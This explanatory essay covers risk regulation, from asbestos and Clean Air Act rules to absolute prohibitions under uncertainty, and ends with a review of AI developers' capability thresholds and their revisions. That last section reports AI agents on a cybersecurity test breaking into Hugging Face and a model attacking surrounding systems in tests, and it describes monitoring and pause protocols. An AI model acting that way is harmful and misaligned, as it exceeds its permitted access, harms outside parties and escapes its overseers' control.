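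The new process was also slow. The EPA selected asbestos in December 2016 as one of its first ten chemicals to evaluate and published a draft evaluation in March 2020. The EPA (2021) explained that it had split the work in two after a court ruled in 2019 that it should not have excluded "legacy uses", such as old insulation in buildings. The first part covered chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported.

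In March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile asbestos. It gave brake makers six months after the rule took effect and most users of sheet gaskets two years, until May 2026. Chlorine producers, which use asbestos in the diaphragms of their equipment, received between five and 12 years, with the last deadline in 2036.

Industry groups challenged the rule in the Fifth Circuit, the court that had struck down the first ban in 1991. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited that decision in its *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* (2024). In June 2025, under a new administration, the EPA said it would reconsider the rule, but it dropped that plan a month later. The rule's timetable still allowed some chlorine producers to use asbestos in 2026, 47 years after the agency began work on a ban.

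The 2016 amendments did lead to more regulation. In 2024 the EPA also banned most uses of the solvent methylene chloride and all uses of another, trichloroethylene, though it delayed the ban for some uses. But Congress added deadlines for evaluating chemicals at the same time as it barred the EPA from considering cost when deciding whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk, so it is unclear from the bans which change mattered more.

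### When a ban raises another risk

A ban saves lives only if people replace the product with something safer. The net benefit is the harm from the old product minus the harm from its replacement. Regulators call the problem of harmful replacements risk substitution, and it was one of the main reasons the asbestos ban failed in court.

Brakes accounted for most of the expected benefit. Manufacturers were already switching new cars to brakes designed without asbestos, and the court thought a ban on asbestos brakes in new cars might be reasonable. Older cars had brakes designed around asbestos, and engineers commissioned by the EPA warned that replacement parts without it might not stop a car as well. The bans on replacement linings and pads would have prevented about 160 cancers from 13 years of exposure, or about 12 per year of exposure. About 45,000 Americans were dying on the roads each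 year, so a 0.03 percent increase in those deaths would have cancelled the gain. Nobody had shown that deaths would rise by that much, but the EPA had not studied whether they would.

The court's comparison for pipe was weaker. Plastic pipe is made from vinyl chloride, and the court cited an estimate that plants making the plastic cause up to 20 cancer deaths a year. It compared this with the three or four lives that banning asbestos pipe would save over 13 years. But the estimate covered the whole industry, not just the extra plastic needed to replace asbestos pipe, and it appears to date from before the EPA limited vinyl chloride emissions in 1976. According to Van Houtven and Cropper's data, that limit reduced cancers from 11 a year to about half of one.

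A balancing standard at least lets officials make such comparisons, which the Delaney Clause does not allow, as the dispute over cosmetic dyes showed. But a duty to study substitutes gives manufacturers a way to delay a rule, since almost every alternative has some risk. The Fifth Circuit tried to limit such delay by requiring the EPA to examine a substitute only when someone produced credible evidence that it was harmful.

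Health-based limits leave more room to avoid bad substitutes than bans do. A factory that must reduce its emissions can change its equipment, use less of the chemical or switch to another. It can still choose a bad substitute, but the law does not force it to.

### What the Clean Air Act studies measure

The evidence most favourable to health-based limits concerns ordinary air pollution. In *The Benefits and Costs of the Clean Air Act, 1970 to 1990* (1997), the EPA modelled the air Americans breathed and the air they would have breathed if controls had stayed at their 1970 level. It estimated that the Act had prevented about 205,000 early deaths in 1990 alone. Its central estimate of the benefits over the 20 years was $22 trillion, compared with about $0.5 trillion in costs. A second study in 2011 estimated that the 1990 amendments would bring about $2 trillion in benefits in 2020, at a cost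 of $65 billion.

Most of the benefits come from fewer deaths caused by fine particles, so the estimates depend on how well researchers have measured the link between particles and deaths, and on the value of a statistical life. The first study's estimates ranged from about $6 trillion to $49 trillion, and even the lowest was more than ten times the cost. The results are strong evidence that a law with health-only goals can do more economic good than harm.

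The EPA's findings provide little evidence about whether excluding cost made the Act work better, because the EPA studied the whole Act, including vehicle standards and other rules in which regulators do consider cost. States could also choose cheaper ways to meet the national limits. If each of those measures would have passed a cost-benefit test, a balancing law could have produced the same results.

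A large total benefit also doesn't show that each additional reduction was worthwhile. Suppose the first cut in pollution costs $1 billion and brings $50 billion in benefits, and a further cut costs $10 billion and brings $5 billion. Together they bring $55 billion in benefits for $11 billion, but the second cut costs twice as much as it brings in benefits. Benefits far above costs may also mean that the limits were too lenient and that a cost-benefit test would have required stricter ones. The EPA's analysis of its 2024 particle limit estimated benefits at many times the cost, which suggests that this limit may be too lenient.

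### The preference for zero

Experiments suggest that people value eliminating a risk more than the number of injuries or deaths prevented would justify. Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1987), in *An Investigation of the Rationality of Consumer Valuations of Multiple Health Risks*, asked shoppers how much extra they would pay for a safer insecticide. The ordinary product caused 15 poisonings for every 10,000 bottles. Shoppers would pay $1.04 a bottle to reduce this to ten and another 34 cents to reduce it to five. They would pay a further $2.41 to reduce it from five to zero, although each step prevented the same number of poisonings.

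In *Attitudes Toward Managing Hazardous Waste*, Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther (1993) tested the same preference by asking people to rank clean-up plans for two waste sites. One site caused eight cancers a year and the other caused four. Two of the plans each prevented six cancers a year. A third prevented only five but eliminated the risk at the site that caused four. Of the respondents, 42 percent ranked the third plan above at least one of the others, which meant accepting an extra cancer each year in exchange for making one site completely safe.

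Psychologists call this zero-risk bias. The name fits the second experiment, because respondents knew exactly how many people each plan would save. Outside an experiment, zero can have advantages. A shopper who buys an insecticide with no poison in it doesn't have to trust the manufacturer's estimate of five in 10,000, and a town with no waste left doesn't have to keep testing its water. People may therefore prefer a ban partly because they distrust the numbers, and the EPA's changing estimates for asbestos and benzene make that distrust easier to understand. But if the numbers are roughly right, spending money to prevent the last few cases at one site can leave more people to die at another.

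## When does it make sense to forbid weighing at all?

A preference for zero risk looks irrational only if the estimates of costs and benefits are roughly right and the people using them are competent and honest. Some defenders of absolute standards doubt that these conditions hold. Others think that the weighing itself is too burdensome, or object to comparing lives with money.

### Losses that should not have a price

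In *Pricing the Priceless*, Heinzerling and Ackerman (2002) called cost-benefit analysis a deeply flawed method that gives biased and misleading results. They argued that money cannot meaningfully express the value of life, health or nature. In their view, an agency that puts a dollar value on avoided deaths creates a market in human lives without the consent of the people who may die.

Economists answer that the value of a statistical life is not the price of a life. Someone who would pay $142 to escape a one in 100,000 chance of death has not agreed to die for $14.2 million. This answer is good for tiny risks like the bread preservative's, but weaker for large risks to a few people. Hardly anyone would accept an even chance of death for $7.1 million, although the same arithmetic gives that price.

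The better objection to Heinzerling and Ackerman is that budgets are limited even if nobody puts a price on life. Suppose an agency can spend $100 million on a programme that would prevent one death or on another that would prevent ten. It doesn't need a dollar value for life to prefer the second, and if it refuses to compare them, it may let nine more people die. So their argument supports a cap on the risk that one person must bear for other people's profit, but it gives little help in choosing between two ways of saving lives.

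### Resisting pressure

An official who is allowed to consider cost can be pressured to find it too high. The pressure is often greatest late in a project, after a company has spent its money. The unions in the 1961 reactor case feared this. If the law fixes the answer in advance, the official has no authority to give way.

Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards when Compliance Costs are Private Information*, modelled a regulator that can set a requirement at the start or wait to see what firms do. Waiting lets it infer firms' costs from their behaviour and choose a more suitable requirement. But a firm that is large relative to its market will then act to move the requirement in its favour. For example, it might delay buying affordable filters to make them look unaffordable. It gains nothing from this if the regulator has already set the requirement.

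In the model, a regulator that sets a requirement at the start also gives up the information that firms' behaviour would have revealed. Waiting works better when compliance costs are very uncertain and firms can adjust cheaply afterwards.

A fixed rule also binds only the people who cannot change it. When the FDA had no discretion over saccharin, and the courts had none over the Tellico Dam, people who wanted an exception turned to Congress, which granted one both times. But an exception from a legislature requires a public majority vote, which is harder to win than one official's agreement. Red No. 3 had no support comparable to that of saccharin's millions of users.

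### The cost of deciding

Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes legal commands by when their content is decided. The content of a rule, such as a speed limit, is set beforehand, while that of a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, is left for later judgement. Rules usually cost more to write, but standards cost more to use because people must work out what they require and courts must decide afterwards whether people got it right. Kaplow added that people are more likely to comply with a command if they can find out cheaply what it means.

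The choice between a fixed rule and case-by-case judgement depends partly on how often the same question comes up. Suppose a rule costs $1 million to write and $100 to apply to each case, while case-by-case judgement costs $100,000 to set up and $2,000 for each case. The rule is cheaper overall from the 474th case onwards.

A rule written in advance will also forbid some harmless conduct and allow some harmful conduct. If the rule in this example wrongly blocks one useful project in every 100 cases, and each such project is worth $1 million, the mistakes cost an average of $10,000 a case, more than five times the $1,900 saved on judgement.

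Kaplow's argument also doesn't justify ignoring cost. A regulator could run a cost-benefit analysis once, publish the resulting limit, and have officials apply it without any further weighing.

### Harms too rare to estimate

Nobody can check a forecast of a disaster expected once in a million years, whereas road safety officials can check theirs against next year's crashes. An error in the forecast also matters more when the possible loss is larger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* makes this point about the distant effects of any action: if the stakes are large enough, a small change in probability makes a large change in expected value.

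Suppose a new technology would bring $50 million in benefits but might cause a $1 trillion disaster. Experts can say only that the chance of disaster is between one in a million and one in 1,000. The expected loss is then between $1 million and $1 billion, so the benefits may far exceed it or fall far short of it.

Philosophers disagree about what to do with such a range. Some hold that there is no fact about which option is better. Others would permit any option that is better on at least one probability in the range, so here the agency may either approve or refuse the technology. A third group gives extra weight to the unfavourable end of the range, which can justify refusing the technology without settling on a single probability.

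That last approach has a difficulty, because refusing can also be dangerous. In Judge Williams's imagined energy shortage, for example, an expensive reactor safety rule caused more deaths than it prevented. If a refusal might also lead to a rare disaster, caution no longer favours either side. Whoever gives the most alarming estimate may also decide the outcome, even with little evidence. The argument is most convincing when people know what they would give up by refusing and can reverse the decision later. A ban on a food colour meets both conditions, but a ban on a major source of electricity may meet neither.

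### What an absolute rule means when nobody is certain

An absolute prohibition is easy to follow when people know what their actions will do. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith 2006) examines what such a prohibition requires when there is only a chance that an action will cause the forbidden result.

Suppose a law forbids causing a fatal explosion, whatever the benefit. If it forbids every act that might cause one, nobody may run a refinery or heat a house with gas. If it forbids only acts that are certain to cause one, it never applies, because nobody can be certain in advance. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considered both extremes and a compromise, a cutoff probability above which no benefit can justify the act and below which a large enough benefit can.

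Under a cutoff, individually acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one. Suppose the cutoff is 1%, and ten companies each want to build a refinery with a 0.9% chance of a fatal explosion. Each refinery is lawful, but the chance that at least one explodes is 1 − 0.991^10, or 8.6%. If one company proposed all ten as a single project, the regulator would have to refuse.

In Smith and Jackson's example, two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A marksman can stop a skier only by shooting him. His moral code allows him to shoot a deliberate killer but never an innocent person, and he can't be sure which each skier is. Suppose he may shoot only if the chance of killing an innocent person is below 10%, and each skier has an 8% chance of being innocent. He may shoot either skier but not both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 2*p* − *p*²,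 or 15.4%, where *p* is the chance for each. If he judged each shot separately, he could kill both skiers with two bullets but not with one.

Small risks also add up over time. Lee-Stronach's *Morality, Uncertainty* describes a society that runs a small, permissible risk every week. If the weekly risk of disaster is 0.1%, the chance of at least one disaster is 5% over a year and 41% over ten years.

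One reply is to apply the cutoff to the total risk. Aviation regulators do something similar when they divide an allowance for crashes among 100 possible system failures. Huemer objected that someone must then decide whose risks belong in the total, and used criminal trials to show the problem. If each convicted defendant had a one in 100,000 chance of being innocent, a million convictions would punish about ten innocent people. If all juries share one allowance, the standard of proof must rise with each conviction. If each jury has its own, a juror who has served before may have to demand more evidence than another juror on the same case. Aviation regulators avoid this problem because they divide the allowance within one aircraft, whereas a shared allowance for refineries would favour whoever applied first.

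*Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (Aboodi and two co-authors, 2008) applies the cutoff to each possible victim instead. Each skier faces only an 8% chance of dying innocent, so the marksman may shoot both. Safety law does much the same when it limits individual risk. In reply, Huemer imagined a soldier who can end a war either by shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent or by letting a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. With a 10% cutoff for each person, he must destroy the city, because each inhabitant of the ten cities faces a risk of only 10%. A limit on individual risk therefore needs a limit on total risk as well, and setting that limit brings back the problem of whose risks to count.

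Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, defended cutoffs by judging each choice separately, even if one bullet carries out two choices. The marksman may then shoot both skiers with one bullet if he could also have shot them one at a time, but he may not fire if his only option is to hit both at once. Tarsney admitted that this is very hard to accept, but thought the alternatives were worse. An agent who takes 1,000 separate 1% risks of killing an innocent person has about a 99.996% chance of killing at least one. Anyone who allows all 1,000 risks but forbids a killing that is certain has to explain the difference.

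Tarsney also tried to show that a cutoff need not be arbitrary. Suppose you may have promised to help a friend paint a house, but would rather go to a big game. On an absolutist view, keeping a promise is better than any pleasure, and breaking one is worse than any disappointment. If the chance that you promised is at least 50%, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some, so you have no reason to choose the game. The 50% cutoff follows from the ranking alone. It falls to 40% in a version where your team might lose. Tarsney conceded that a judge should not punish someone who has a 49% chance of being innocent, and presented the result as a minimum. Regulators would need a far lower cutoff for a reactor or a refinery, and the argument in its simple form does not provide one.

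Lee-Stronach lists five things a workable absolute rule should do: give an answer in every case, forbid some acts that might not cause the forbidden result, permit some that might, treat morally equivalent acts alike, and require the less wrongful of two acts that are otherwise equally good. Lee-Stronach then proves that no rule can do even the first four if it judges an act only by that act's own risk. Rules that compare an act with its alternatives can fall outside the proof, such as a duty to choose whichever option is least likely to cause the forbidden result.

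Taken literally, that duty would require people to reduce the risk at any cost. Lee-Stronach avoids this by ignoring very small probabilities, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One problem, which Barrington (2022) discusses in *Deontological decision theory*, is that the answer can depend on how someone divides up the possibilities. If a regulator ignores chances below 0.1%, an engineer could describe a 2% risk of explosion as 40 separate faults with a 0.05% chance each, and the regulator would ignore them all.

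Lazar (2019) and Lee-Stronach proposed another solution, which caps how much benefits can count. Suppose that saving lives can add at most 100 points and that killing an innocent person subtracts 1,000. Then no number of lives saved can justify an act that is certain to kill an innocent person, but a large enough benefit may justify a 10% risk of doing so. The drawback is that if saving a million lives already scores 99 points, saving a billion can score only one more.

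Huemer would abandon absolute rules and give the forbidden result a very large but finite weight *W*, so that a chance *p* of causing it counts as *p* × *W*. In safety law, this would be a balancing standard that strongly favours safety, much like the British test of gross disproportion.

Lawmakers can avoid this problem more simply by forbidding something that people can check. A baker knows whether the dough contains an additive, so a ban on that additive needs no cutoff. The uncertainty then lies in the earlier decision to list the additive. The Delaney Clause made that decision depend on a finding that the additive caused cancer, and the FDA spent decades arguing about what counted as such a finding.

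### One hundred proposals

The arguments about pressure, decision costs and rare harms all concern whether officials can weigh costs and benefits well enough. The encyclopedia points out that even if the best choice is the one with the best expected result, calculating expected results may be a poor way to find it. An invented example shows how bad the calculation must be before a cruder method does better.

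Suppose an agency receives 100 proposals, each worth 10 if approved. Ninety are fairly safe, with a 0.01% chance of a disaster that costs 10,000. The expected loss from each is 1, so approving one gains 9 on average. The other ten have a 2% chance of the same disaster. The expected loss from each is 200, so approving one loses 190 on average. The agency has four possible procedures:

| Procedure | Safe proposals approved | Dangerous proposals approved | Expected result | Chance of at least one disaster |
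|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate weighing | 90 | 0 | +810 | 0.9% |
| Simple screen | 81 | 2 | +349 | 4.7% |
| Total ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighing that understates the dangerous risks 25-fold | 90 | 10 | −1,090 | 19% |

In the last row, the analysts think the dangerous proposals have a 0.08% chance of disaster instead of 2%. The expected loss then appears to be 8, less than the benefit of 10, so they approve everything. The simple screen looks for a visible warning sign, without any calculation. It stops eight of the ten dangerous proposals and nine of the safe ones.

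Faulty weighing is the worst procedure, but it usually looks like the best because there is an 81% chance that no disaster follows. When none does, the agency records a gain of 1,000, more than accurate weighing could produce, and its officials would have no reason to suspect their estimates.

The screen can do better than weighing even if the analysts misjudge only some of the dangerous proposals. Each one they wrongly approve lowers the total by 190. Weighing yields +430 with two such mistakes, which is still better than the screen, but +240 with three, which is worse. With five it yields −140, and the agency would have done better to ban everything.

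The size of the error matters less gradually, because even a large error does no harm until it crosses a threshold. A proposal breaks even when its chance of disaster is 0.1%, so analysts who understate a 2% risk 19-fold still reject it, and the agency still gets the full +810. If they understate it 21-fold, they approve it. If the same wrong assumption leads them to understate the risk of all ten dangerous proposals by that much, they will approve all ten. Boeing made this kind of error when it assumed how pilots would react, because the assumption applied to every 737 MAX.

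An agency can also apply the screen first and then weigh whatever passes. If the weighing is accurate, this yields +729, which is 81 less than weighing alone. If the weighing is faulty, it yields +349, which is 1,439 more than faulty weighing alone. The screen is therefore worth adding if the chance that the weighing has failed in this way is more than about 5%. If the agency had to choose between the screen and weighing, the screen would be better only if that chance exceeded 24%. A total ban would be better than weighing only if it exceeded 43%.

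### When each kind of rule does better

Weighing works best when mistakes are discovered quickly, as they are with road crashes, and when the people making the estimates have nothing to gain or lose from the answer. The analysis must also cost little compared with what is at stake. If each proposal needed a study costing 5, and the screen were free, even accurate weighing would yield only +310, less than the screen would.

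A screen needs a warning sign that appears in most dangerous proposals and few safe ones. The aviation rule that no single failure may be catastrophic is this kind of screen, since engineers can apply it without estimating a probability. Companies may learn to redesign dangerous proposals so that they pass. If the screen stopped only six of the ten dangerous proposals instead of eight, it would yield −31, slightly worse than a ban.

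A total ban works better than weighing each proposal when dangerous proposals are common and hard to identify. With a screen as accurate as the one in the example, the ban becomes the better choice once 18 of the 100 proposals are dangerous. A ban also makes more sense when people lose little by giving up the benefits, as with food colours.

Irreversible harm further strengthens the case for a ban. The calculation assumes that later gains can help offset a loss of 10,000. Suppose instead that one disaster ends everything, and that the agency faces ten such batches of proposals in a row. The chance of getting through all ten without a disaster is 12% if it approves everything, 62% with the screen, 91% with accurate weighing and 100% with a ban. An accurate analyst would also assign a much larger loss to such a disaster. If that loss exceeded 100,000, even the safe proposals would not be worth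 their risk, and accurate weighing would reject all 100. The agency would then lose nothing by adopting a ban, and the ban would protect it from its own mistakes.

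## What do AI capability thresholds forbid, and have they held?

The companies that build the most powerful AI models have written their own safety rules for disasters too rare to forecast well. Most of these rules rely on capability thresholds. A capability threshold is something a model might be able to do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. The developer promises to add safeguards or stop once a model can do it. METR, the nonprofit that introduced the idea in 2023, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Twelve developers had published one by then.

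The biology rule in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how a threshold works:

1. OpenAI names the ability. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon, compared with the tools available in 2021.
2. It tests for the ability. Automated tests cover five stages of making a biological weapon, from the idea to the release, and OpenAI chooses in advance the scores that count as a warning. Experts may follow up with slower studies, including laboratory work.
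3. It adds safeguards. The company can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor users, restrict access, and protect the model's files from theft.
4. If the safeguards are not ready, OpenAI may not release the model. At a higher level, called "Critical", it must also stop developing it.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff, considers all the evidence, not just test scores, before deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI treats every test result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since users may later find ways to get more out of it.

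The threshold therefore allows a model to have the dangerous ability, but forbids going ahead with that model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't state what probability of it would be acceptable. The NRC has similar freedom to decide what "adequate protection" means, but it judges reactors it doesn't own, while OpenAI judges its own models.

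### Thresholds that state the risk itself

A risk threshold is a probability and severity of harm above which an activity is unacceptable. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example that the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause X amount of economic damage must not increase by more than Y percentage points. The aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours is the same type of rule.

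Koessler and colleagues considered risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because they refer directly to the harm people want to avoid. But they thought nobody could yet estimate the risks from AI reliably enough to base decisions mainly on those estimates. They recommended that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those.

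Suppose a developer will accept an increase of at most 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance that its model contributes to a biological attack that kills thousands. It estimates that 50 novices a year will try to carry one out. The model can then raise each novice's chance of success by at most 0.001 ÷ 50, or one in 50,000, and the developer can set its capability threshold at that level of help. If a new model raises each novice's chance by one in 10,000, it adds 0.5 percentage points of risk, so the developer needs safeguards that stop at least 80 percent of attempts.

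The calculation explains why the threshold was set at that level, but it depends on a guess that 50 novices would try. If 500 would try, the model could be allowed to give each only a tenth as much help. Koessler and colleagues also argued that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to decide how much risk the public should bear.

### The rules at three companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all use capability thresholds in their frameworks, and none of the frameworks includes an acceptable probability of disaster. The table compares the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework with the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and the April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

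| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities | helping to make chemical or biological weapons; sabotage by a model; automating research | biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; manipulation; automating AI research; evading human control |
| Who decides | the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | company leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | an "appropriate governance function" |
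| Duty to stop | delay development if it has a clear lead, or if every close rival has strong safeguards that it has not matched | no release at High, and no further development at Critical, without safeguards | no release until the remaining risk is acceptable |
| If a rival goes ahead | the industry-wide recommendations do not bind Anthropic alone | may lower its safeguards, on conditions | may count rivals' weaker safeguards as a reason to accept a risk |
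| Who can change the rules | the board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | company leaders, after the Safety Advisory Group's review | unnamed corporate bodies, with a review at least once a year |

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust to help keep the company to its public mission. The Trust can give its views on changes to the policy but cannot veto them.

The frameworks also treat benefits differently. Google DeepMind wants its safeguards to be proportionate, "thus balancing safety with innovation", and advises against the strictest security for some dangerous models because it would hinder innovation. Anthropic promises to explain in regular risk reports whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Both companies use balancing standards. OpenAI's test of whether safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk does not mention benefits, so its wording is closer to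 a health-based standard.

All three companies make some allowance for competitors. OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model at the High or Critical level without comparable protection. It must say so publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk. Google DeepMind reasons that if the public can already use an equally capable model with few safeguards, releasing another adds little danger.

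That reasoning is sound for one release but can fail for a series of them, just as ten refineries that each meet a risk limit can together exceed it. If ten developers each add a tenth as much danger as the first unguarded model did, the total danger doubles.

Anthropic requires more scrutiny when it uses this argument. If comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company must publish the comparison, and both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. But Anthropic must delay only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable models, or if all its close competitors can make strong arguments that their models are safe. It therefore has no duty to delay in a close race if even one close competitor can't make such arguments.

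### How the promises to stop changed

Anthropic made a firmer commitment in its first policy, in September 2023. It promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The policy allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent.

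The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy retained the promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but a footnote added a broader exception: Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. The revision also dropped the fixed list of tests. Anthropic disclosed that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It concluded that these lapses posed minimal risk and that the policy needed more flexibility, and it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six.

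In February 2026, Anthropic removed the unilateral promise. It now separates the safeguards it expects to carry out whatever others do from those it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For a model that could automate AI research, the company plan includes security research, detailed logs of AI development and tests for bad behaviour. The industry recommendation, which is much stricter, is to make a strong argument that nobody, including a team backed by a powerful government, would become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model.

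Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The company acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The argument has some force, because a pause by one company does not remove the danger from the others. But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, none of them stops. A public promise to stop can help by giving rivals and governments a reason to believe that a pause is possible. Anthropic tries to keep that benefit by making conditional promises, but these would take effect only if a rival acted first or fell well behind.

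After readers questioned the new text, Anthropic clarified in April that it could still pause in any circumstances, and it says it would "strongly consider" doing so. Pausing is now left to Anthropic's discretion, and the earlier duty to pause is gone.

OpenAI (2023) called its first framework a "living document". It allowed the company to release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and to continue developing one only if that risk was "high" or lower. Fortune (2025) reported that the April 2025 revision abandoned the release limit, since OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models with appropriate safeguards. But a model with dangerous abilities could already have qualified for release under the 2023 framework if safeguards reduced its risk enough. The larger changes were the competitor clause and the removal of persuasion from the list of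 tracked dangers.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised a sharper focus on the most important risks and stronger requirements for safeguards. The company decided to track only dangers that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy, and it concluded that persuasion did not fit. Google DeepMind has what it calls an exploratory threshold for "harmful manipulation". A critical response, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the clearer structure and the attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it argued that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI generally did not specify how certain it had to be that a safeguard worked.

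Google DeepMind (2024) began with a softer promise. If a model reached a warning level before safeguards were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or take other steps such as running more precise tests. The 2026 version makes security a condition of further development, but it lets the company accept any level of security it judges adequate. It requires the other safeguards only before public release or, for some dangers, before high-risk use by the company's own staff. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the update, found that it improved the framework overall, but called its new governance section thin and criticised its reliance on internal judgement.

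### When a company cannot rule out an ability

In May 2025, Anthropic switched on a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3, for its new model Claude Opus 4. It did so because it could no longer clearly rule out, as it had for every earlier model, that the model could significantly help someone with basic training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model could do this, but its written policy required it to show that a model was far enough from a threshold before treating it as safe. US food law similarly puts the burden of proof on manufacturers of new additives.

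The threshold held in that case, but eight days before the launch Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protecting the model's files from sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger from weapons came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, which they could do without stealing the model. That may be right, but the change meant Anthropic never had to show that it met the earlier standard.

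The threshold for automating AI research proved harder to apply. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, and replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

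Anthropic has since revised the definition twice. A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. If better computers and methods normally made AI nine times as effective each year, by Anthropic's measure, doubling the speed would fit two years of progress into one, a gain of 81 times (9 × 9).

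In July 2026, Anthropic added that AI would not meet this second test if overall progress stayed constant or slowed, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. For example, if human researchers were running out of ideas and their progress had fallen by half, AI tools that doubled it would only restore the old speed. The exclusion makes sense because Anthropic wants the threshold to identify runaway self-improvement. It also means that the company could depend heavily on AI for its research without crossing that part of the threshold.

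### Astra and the duty to halt

The first serious test of OpenAI's highest level, Critical, came in cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems from a general instruction. Under the framework, OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

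OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements.

OpenAI had already been alarmed by a separate incident in July, which did not involve Astra. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed that the company had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as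 the work being monitored. If the monitors flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

Fortune (2026) described this as OpenAI's first pause for safety reasons and noted that the company had committed in its framework to pausing at the Critical threshold. But the threshold was only part of the reason, since OpenAI cited both the break-in and the evidence about Astra and later described the two-week pause as a response to the break-in.

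OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. In expert tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that could run commands on a user's computer. The same document announced that OpenAI's safeguards were good enough for release, and the company released the model on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). It initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers.

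Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how one reads the duty to halt. The company slowed its work at considerable cost and did not release Astra until it had judged the safeguards sufficient, but it never stopped all development of the model. OpenAI could argue that until 1 September it only suspected that Astra was at the Critical level, and that by then it had written the necessary standards. On that reading, the halt ends once OpenAI specifies safeguards it considers adequate, and no outsider has to agree. Similar doubt about Claude Opus 4 had been enough for Anthropic to apply all the safeguards for the next level.

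The evidence for Astra's safeguards was encouraging but limited. In tests that tried to trick it, Astra refused 91.5 percent of harmful requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other protections had to catch the remaining 8.5 percent. In tests based on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding computer systems 56 percent of the time when its usual safeguards were absent, and Astra never did. But Astra could still fail in rare cases. If there had been 300 such tests, a true failure rate of about 1 percent would still be plausible.

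OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was still in progress on 18 August, after the company had said it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra.

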